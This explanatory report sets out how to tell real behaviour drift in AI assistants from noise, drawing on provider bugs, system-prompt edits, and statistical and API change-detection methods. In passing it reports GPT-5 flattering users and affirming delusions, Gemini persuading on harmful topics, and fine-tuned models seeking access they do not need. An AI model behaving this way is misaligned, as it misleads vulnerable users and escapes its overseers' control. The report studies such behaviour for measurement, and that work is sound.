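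| Loss of earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on length of answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

In 2025, Anthropic answered the suspicion that it had been saving on computing by stating that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The faults it found were accidental, but small percentages could still reach many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, then after 50 requests

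1 − 0.992^50 ≈ 33%

of users would have met the fault at least once. In fact, a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there. This concentrated the trouble on fewer people, who saw a persistent decline while others saw nothing. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message go to a wrong server.

The fault in word selection shows how a model's style could change without new weights or instructions. When Claude writes, the software ranks the possible next words by probability, discards the least likely and picks at random from the rest. A fault in this ranking sometimes dropped the most probable word. If a model normally chooses "said" 60% of the time, "replied" 30% and "muttered" 10%, then losing "said" would raise "replied" to 75% and "muttered" to 25%. The fault depended on details such as how many requests the hardware was processing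 together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic had fixed a related problem in December 2024 with a workaround that happened to hide this fault. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. Their routine tests didn't catch the fault this exposed, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, announced fixes on 12 September, more than a month after the first complaints.

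Fortune (2026) reported that users again accused Anthropic of secrecy in the spring of 2026, when the company was short of computing power. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that in early February Anthropic had begun letting Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason, and that in March it had lowered the default effort. Anthropic later wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models.

The suspicion was partly right, because lower effort does mean less computation per answer. Anthropic said it lowered the default effort because long reasoning made the program appear frozen and used up people's allowances. It had told users about the change in a message inside the program, though most people kept the new default. The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning did so on every turn instead of once, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also used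 up allowances faster, because the software had to reprocess text it would otherwise have kept ready.

These faults and settings each lasted days or weeks, so they could explain a bad month but not a change in the editor's assistant that has persisted from spring to autumn. A lasting edit to the system prompt or a new model version would be a more likely cause.

### An edit to Claude's published prompt

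Neumann and colleagues compare the rules on fiction with sexual or violent themes in two of Claude's published system prompts. The earlier prompt allowed Claude to write such fiction as long as it remained creative work and didn't directly promote harmful activities. Within months, a later version prohibited "graphic sexual or violent creative writing content".

The earlier rule allowed a graphic battle scene if it didn't encourage real violence, but the later one prohibits it for being graphic, whatever its purpose. A novelist who pasted in the same chapter before and after the rule changed could get help the first time and a refusal the second, and might reasonably conclude that the model had become prudish.

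Neumann and colleagues compared the text of the two prompts but didn't measure how Claude's answers changed. The model might have applied the new rule to milder scenes too, or continued to help with some graphic ones. An edit shows which behaviour the company wanted to change, but finding out how much the behaviour changed would require testing the model with both prompts.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

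In the best-known before-and-after study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tried to measure changes that OpenAI had barely documented. They gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions. One task asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

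*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputes the widespread view that this proved GPT-4 had become less capable, because capability and behaviour differ. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, which the company doesn't repeat for an update. Later fine-tuning can change whether the model uses a capability in response to a particular prompt.

The first version of the study also used only prime numbers, so "prime" was always the correct answer. The critics added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They concluded that neither version of GPT-4 was testing whether the numbers were prime.

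Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, and the 84.0% and 51.1% come from this revision. A model that always said "prime" would score only 50% on it, but one that looked only at the last digit could score about 84%. The critics had left out any composite with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "composite" for those and "prime" for everything else would get nearly all the primes and 67% of the composites right.

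This shortcut would score 84%, exactly what GPT-4 scored in March. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used it, but it shows that a model could get that score without any real ability to test for primes. The drop to 51% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 lost capability, but strong evidence that its behaviour changed, because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step and called 98.7% of the numbers composite.

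James Zou himself told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. The distinction may not help someone whose prompts have stopped working very much. As the critics also point out, users build habits around a model's behaviour, and when their usual prompt no longer brings out an ability, they lose that ability until they find another prompt that does.

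### ChatGPT-5 under one API name

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI offered separately. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a larger reversal under a single name. OpenAI offers programmers the alias gpt-5-chat-latest and says it points to the version of GPT-5 currently in ChatGPT.

The test used 14 opening messages, most of them about conspiracy theories or signs of mania. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns. GPT-5 then scored each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and treating delusions as true, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help. In the original run, in mid-August 2025, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

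They ran the same comparison with GPT-4o, and its results stayed about the same, so the simulated user and the scoring probably hadn't changed. The size of the reversal is less certain, because there were only 14 conversations for each model on each date and GPT-5 scored them. Research assistants who graded the October conversations also found more helpful than harmful behaviour, but only by a factor of 2.6.

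The study can't identify what OpenAI changed, which could have been the weights, a hidden instruction or a safety filter. It also doesn't show that people using the app saw the same reversal. In October, GPT-4o's harmful-behaviour score was 12.7 per turn through the API but 7.4 in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. The app may add its own instructions and filters, so API tests can misrepresent what ordinary users experience.

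A provider can also retire a model version while researchers are studying it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics. While the researchers were designing the test, Google twice replaced the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro they were using. In some categories, including physical violence, the newest version tried to persuade people about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones. A single figure reported for "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could have been far off within months.

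### What the companies disclose

According to Neumann and colleagues, most providers keep their system prompts confidential and tell their models not to reveal them. Anthropic and xAI are partial exceptions. Anthropic publishes its prompts without the injected reminders. xAI updated its GitHub collection of prompts by hand in July 2025, which Willison considered inadequate after instructions missing from it came to light.

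OpenAI has published some of its instructions, including parts of the Nerdy prompt. But in August 2025, Willison found that GPT-5 received hidden text even when programmers supplied their own system prompt. He asked for the date and told the model to speak French, and it gave the correct date in French. Another user extracted what appeared to be the rest of the hidden text, which set the default level of detail to 3 out of 10. Willison thought it was probably genuine but couldn't confirm it. A programmer who had fixed the model version and written the whole visible prompt could still have seen shorter answers if OpenAI had lowered that number.

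Release notes have improved since Willison (2023) called their absence possibly the biggest story in the argument over GPT-4. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to announce even "subtle" updates to ChatGPT's models and to list their known limitations. Anthropic publishes notes for each version of Claude Code, and in April 2026 it set up an account on X to explain product decisions. Both of its post-mortems give the dates and causes of the problems, which is more useful to someone trying to explain an odd result than a note that quality has improved.

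Fixed versions exist mainly for programmers. OpenAI offers dated versions of GPT-5 alongside an alias whose underlying version changes, and Google gave its Gemini previews dates. Either company can retire its dated versions. According to Kaplan, providers were still updating models without changing their names as of October 2026.

### Quick fixes and public notice

The best argument for acting without notice is that a faulty update can do harm every hour it stays in place. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If some of them were being encouraged to act on impulse, delaying a fix until a notice could go out on Monday would have been hard to defend. Publishing the exact wording of a safeguard can also help people get around it, and a company may want to keep secret a prompt that took months to develop.

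Secrecy also makes mistakes last longer. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the faults of 2026. Users can write such reports more easily if they know what changed and when. Researchers need the same information, since a safety test of one version may be a poor guide to the next. Users seem to want it too. In a survey of 109 people by Neumann and colleagues, most wanted to know about system prompts and have some control over them, though the sample is small and people may ask for more information than they would read.

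An edit made overnight can cause problems because it gets less testing, and Anthropic's length limit did damage even after weeks of tests. This is a reason to treat an urgent edit as temporary and test it properly afterwards.

In most cases, a company can make the fix first and publish a dated note within a day or two. The note could name the affected products and the behaviour it meant to change, without quoting a sensitive safeguard. A line such as "12 June: shorter sentences by default in writing tasks" would be enough for the editor. She could compare the date with her Friday chapters and add an instruction to leave long sentences alone.

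## How can real drift be told from noise and traced to its source?

People who think an assistant has changed are usually relying on a few answers they remember. Those answers would have differed somewhat even if the assistant had stayed the same, and each was a response to a different chapter. Readers also notice a phrase more often once they have learned to spot it. To establish drift, an editor needs to compare answers to the same requests from two dates, with enough answers to make chance an unlikely explanation.

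A change in the mix of requests can look exactly like a change in the assistant. Say it splits 10% of the long sentences in narrative passages and 40% of those in explanatory ones. If explanatory passages contain 20% of her authors' long sentences in spring and 60% in autumn, the overall rate rises from 16% to 28%, although the assistant treats each kind of passage as it always did. She can correct for this by applying the spring mix to the autumn rates:

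adjusted autumn rate = Σ (spring share of each kind) · (autumn rate for that kind)

Here that gives 0.8 · 10% + 0.2 · 40% = 16%, the same as in spring.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies this kind of correction to four weeks of repeated conversations with GPT-4.1. When users were in distress, the estimated probability that the model set a boundary, pushed back or referred them elsewhere rose by 3.7 percentage points a week, while another kind of response declined. That decline remained when the researchers held the mix of users' states at its first-week values. The labels for these states are broad, so users' messages could still have changed in ways the correction misses.

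### How much answers vary when nothing has changed

Nicholson tested two small models with prompts that stayed identical from run to run, prompts with small changes of wording, and recycled prompts, which included the model's previous answer. The table shows the number of distinct answers as a share of all runs, and the average word overlap between two answers, which is the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either.

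| Prompt | Temperature | GPT-4o mini: distinct answers | GPT-4o mini: overlap | Llama 3.1 8B: distinct answers | Llama 3.1 8B: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 24% | 0.89 | 9% | 0.97 |
| Reworded | 0 | 57% | 0.63 | 27% | 0.79 |
| Recycled | 0 | 20% | 0.97 | 10% | 0.91 |
| Identical | 0.7 | 99% | 0.52 | 99% | 0.47 |
| Reworded | 0.7 | 100% | 0.44 | 100% | 0.40 |
| Recycled | 0.7 | 100% | 0.71 | 97% | 0.63 |

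At the higher temperature, two answers to the same prompt shared only about half their words. Recycling made the answers more alike, as expected if models copy phrasing from the context.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change what the answer means. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) used embeddings to compare models' answers to prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The average distance between answers was 0.42 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.64 for the older GPT-2 Large. Some of that distance would appear even between two answers to the same prompt.

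*The Wording Effect* (2026) tested whether rewording a problem changes a model's result. It tried about 13 rewordings per problem, and for 67.2% of the problems at least one changed the result. A single rewording would have revealed only 30% of these problems, and five would have revealed 74%. Getting a similar answer after rephrasing a request once therefore doesn't show that the wording is irrelevant. It is safest to test for drift with identical wording on both dates.

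*Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's writing changes over the years as a person's does. The researchers collected 6,086 academic abstracts, Reddit posts and news articles that 412 people wrote between 2012 and 2024. Three models wrote a counterpart to each text on the same topic and at the same length. For every author and model, the researchers averaged each year's texts and measured the distance from one year's average to the next.

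The human authors moved further in meaning than the models in 75% to 85% of the comparisons, depending on the model. In emotional tone, style and apparent personality, they moved further in 76% to 97%, but in vocabulary they did so in only 20% to 33%. Giving the models summaries of their own earlier texts did not change the overall pattern.

The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the study can't show how much provider updates change a model's writing. It is evidence against the idea that a model develops as a writer merely by writing more. The vocabulary result also shows that an unchanged model can use noticeably different words in two batches of text, so a change in its favourite words isn't enough to show that the model has changed.

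### How many answers a comparison needs

Small samples easily produce false trends. If a phrase appears in 10% of an assistant's answers, a batch of 20 has a 12% chance of containing no answers with it and a 13% chance of containing four or more. An editor who saw none in April and four in October could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the habit was new.

Suppose she wants to detect a rise from 10% to 15% of answers. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (its "power"). The number of answers she needs on each date is approximately

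*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 682, and a more exact formula gives 686, so about 690 answers on each date is a sensible target. At one chapter a week, collecting a single batch would take her 13 years. A rise from 10% to 30% would need only about 60 answers on each date.

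Sentences from one chapter tend to resemble each other, so counting sentences instead of chapters helps less than it seems to. Kaplan found that using several wordings of the same question increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold. If the variance tripled here, the editor would need about 2,070 sentences on each date instead of 690.

She also needs to decide in advance what to count. If she tracks 20 unrelated phrases and tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to have changed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if none has. She can use one batch of answers to find a suspicious phrase, but should test that phrase on a separate batch.

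### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Even a large sample can mislead if the measurement has errors. In October 2026, Kaplan proposed checking the measurement the way laboratories check a scale, against itself and against known weights, before trusting it. His main test has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would decline access or resources that its task doesn't require. Each question has six wordings, and a second model classifies each reply as acceptable or not.

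As a check on the instrument, every version of a model answered all the questions twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any difference the instrument measures is noise. Across 40 such comparisons on self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

For the known weights, he fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. He kept the amount of training the same and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared the results with a model trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change behaviour even when the material is harmless.

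He then separated the judge's noise from the models'. The judge classified 600 replies a second time and gave 98.5% of them the same label. In the comparisons he analysed, the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than improving the judge.

A consistent judge can still be biased. Kaplan argues that such biases cancel out if the same judge scores both versions and makes the same errors each time. Using the same judge doesn't guarantee this. In ContextEcho, each judge scored both sides of the comparison, but the judges still disagreed about the direction of a shift.

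The method also includes an estimate of how large a change it could have missed. The smallest shift it would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a result. This came to about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning, and about 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

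These measurements also quantify the shift in Qwen's answers that reasoning hid. The table shows how much Qwen's rate of acceptable answers on self-interest changed, in percentage points, compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

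At 75%, the instrument could rule out a change of more than about 3 points in either direction with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the same weights had shown a 30-point shift. A finding of no change therefore applies only to the setting tested.

Kaplan suggests several possible reasons. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence. Part of the effect could come from the scale. Nearly all answers were acceptable with reasoning on, so there was less room for differences to show.

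The finding may not carry over to commercial assistants. It comes from two small open models, only one of which could reason, and the changes came from deliberate fine-tuning rather than provider updates. The questions also looked like test questions, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently in ordinary use. The finding is still a good reason to record the reasoning setting when checking an assistant's style, and to keep it the same on both dates.

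Measuring one habit at a time also helps. In a preliminary run, the average over seven tendencies moved by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18 points. Similarly, an editor who rates the overall quality of her edits could miss a large change in sentence splitting.

### Detecting a changed model behind an API

Some methods don't measure any particular habit and test only whether an API's output still follows the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a comparison of two samples. A tester sends the same prompts on two dates, or to two providers, and measures how much the answers differ. One way to judge the result is a permutation test, which pools all the answers and splits them at random many times:

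*p* = (random splits with a difference at least as large) / (all random splits)

A small *p* means that chance would rarely produce such a difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method on resellers that claim to offer well-known models, and found that answers from one reseller's "GPT-5" were distinguishable from the official model's. Passing doesn't prove that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the prompts used.

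Comparing whole answers is expensive to do every hour. A much cheaper test works with APIs that report the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens (words or word fragments). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and repeat this several times. They then compare the average logarithm of each token's probability, *āᵢ*, between two periods:

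*S* = (1/*n*) · Σ |*āᵢ*⁽¹⁾ − *āᵢ*⁽²⁾|

where *n* is the number of different tokens observed. In tests on open models, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the whole-answer method.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as offered by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply.

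Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, manage without them by looking for prompts that leave a model almost undecided between two first tokens. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens are *z*₁ and *z*₂, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature *T* is

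*P*₁/*P*₂ = e^((*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*)

At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If an update raises one score by 0.02, the ratio of their probabilities becomes e², or about 7.4, which is a split of 88% to 12%. If one token had led by a full point, the same update would have made no visible difference. The researchers find suitable prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. They tried the method on 131 endpoints. It costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the output text.

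None of these tests identifies what changed, since either new hardware or new weights can trigger them. A detectable change may also have no effect on how the model edits a novel. The tests work best as a signal to retest the habit itself.

### What daily questions can reveal in a chat app

Users of a chat app can also detect changes by asking it the same questions regularly. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues gave 12 models a survey of more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024. According to Vasilyev, the study found both gradual drift and sudden changes, some of which coincided with known updates. Regular measurements like these can show when a change happened, which two isolated measurements can't.

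Vasilyev found three changes in the services during his own month of daily questions about presidential actions and possible reforms. He also asked the Claude models each day for their knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data end. Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026, but on six days in September it gave August 2026. On those days, its comments were 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested. He checked all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29, and fewer than one in 10,000 produced as large a difference in length. Anthropic had probably served a different model or configuration under the same name.

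When Mistral moved a user's account to a new interface, the most visible sign was a renamed option. After the move, the chatbot's comments on presidential actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, and its confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale.

The change in Opus 5 is harder to explain. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 became more neutral. At high effort, it gave 8.0% of the actions a score of zero, compared with 0.3% on the other days before the release. Its scores at maximum effort shifted at the same time, so the effort setting was probably not the cause. Anthropic's published system prompt did not change during the month, and the model's stated knowledge cutoff was the same every day.

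Vasilyev chose these five days because their results looked odd, which would bias any test of them. So he compared all nine days before the release with all 21 days from the release onwards. Even then, 11 of 12 measures differed significantly, but he doesn't know the cause.

### Changing one thing at a time

The editor can now investigate her heavier autumn edits. She still has the spring chapters, her instructions and the edits that the assistant returned. She should send 20 of those chapters again with exactly the same instructions, using the app as she normally does, and count the changes in each pair of edits. If only chance separates them, each new edit is equally likely to be heavier or lighter than the old one. The probability that at least 15 of the 20 differ in the same direction is then

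2 · [C(20, 15) + C(20, 16) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 4.1%

If 15 or more of the new edits are heavier, the assistant or the text around her request has probably changed, because the chapters and instructions are the same. If they aren't heavier, the cause may be her recent chapters or instructions, or she may only have begun to notice an old habit. But a test with 20 chapters can miss a real change. If drift gave each new edit a 70% chance of being heavier, she would find 15 or more heavier edits in only about 42% of tests.

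If she does find a change, she can look for its source by varying one condition and keeping the rest the same.

| Comparison | What a difference implies | What the test can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Old thread or new thread | The earlier turns affect the edits | Their content, their length and any inserted reminders |
| Memory and custom instructions on or off | A stored note or standing instruction affects the edits | Which one, until she removes them singly |
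| Spring's fixed version or a newer one, through the API with the same prompt | The newer model edits differently | Whether the app switched models in the same way |
| Last month's published system prompt or today's, with one fixed version | The new wording affects the edits | Any text that the provider adds but doesn't publish |
| Fixed version through the API or the consumer app | The app uses a different model, prompt or setting | Which of these it is |

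She should run both conditions on the same day and alternate between them, since Sonnet 5's lapses show that a service can change overnight. She should also run each condition several times. If she judges the edits by eye, someone else should shuffle them and remove the labels first.

Even if memory makes the edits heavier today, it may have done so in spring too, so this effect alone doesn't explain a change since then. The evidence that memory caused the change is stronger if switching it off brings the edits of the spring chapters back to their spring level, and stronger still if she finds a note about short sentences that dates from the summer.

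The same problem affects comparisons between the app and the API, which Kirgis and colleagues found could differ considerably on the same day. If she has measurements of both from both dates, she can subtract one change from the other:

change specific to the app = (app in autumn − app in spring) − (API in autumn − API in spring)

With a fixed model version, the second bracket should be close to zero. If it isn't, her way of counting may have changed, or the provider may have changed how it runs the model.

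Causes can also work together. For example, the old model might make 10 changes per 100 sentences without the stored note and 12 with it, while the new model makes 12 without the note and 25 with it. Either deleting the note or returning to the old model would cut the rate from 25 to 12. Either test alone would therefore make one cause seem responsible for nearly all of the rise, although each cause by itself adds only 2 changes per 100 sentences. To find this out, she would have to test all four combinations, which she could do through the API by pasting the note into the prompt.

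If the edits stay heavy in a new thread without memory or custom instructions, the remaining possible causes are the provider's model, instructions and settings. If the spring version edits more lightly than the new one through the API, the new model is the most likely cause. If both edit equally lightly there, the cause is more likely to be something in the app. An outsider can't identify which part of the app is responsible, and can't compare the versions at all if the provider has retired the spring one.

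She can prepare for the next change by saving a fixed set of passages and running them every month in a new chat without memory. With each result, she should record the date, the exact instructions, the model name shown and the reasoning setting.
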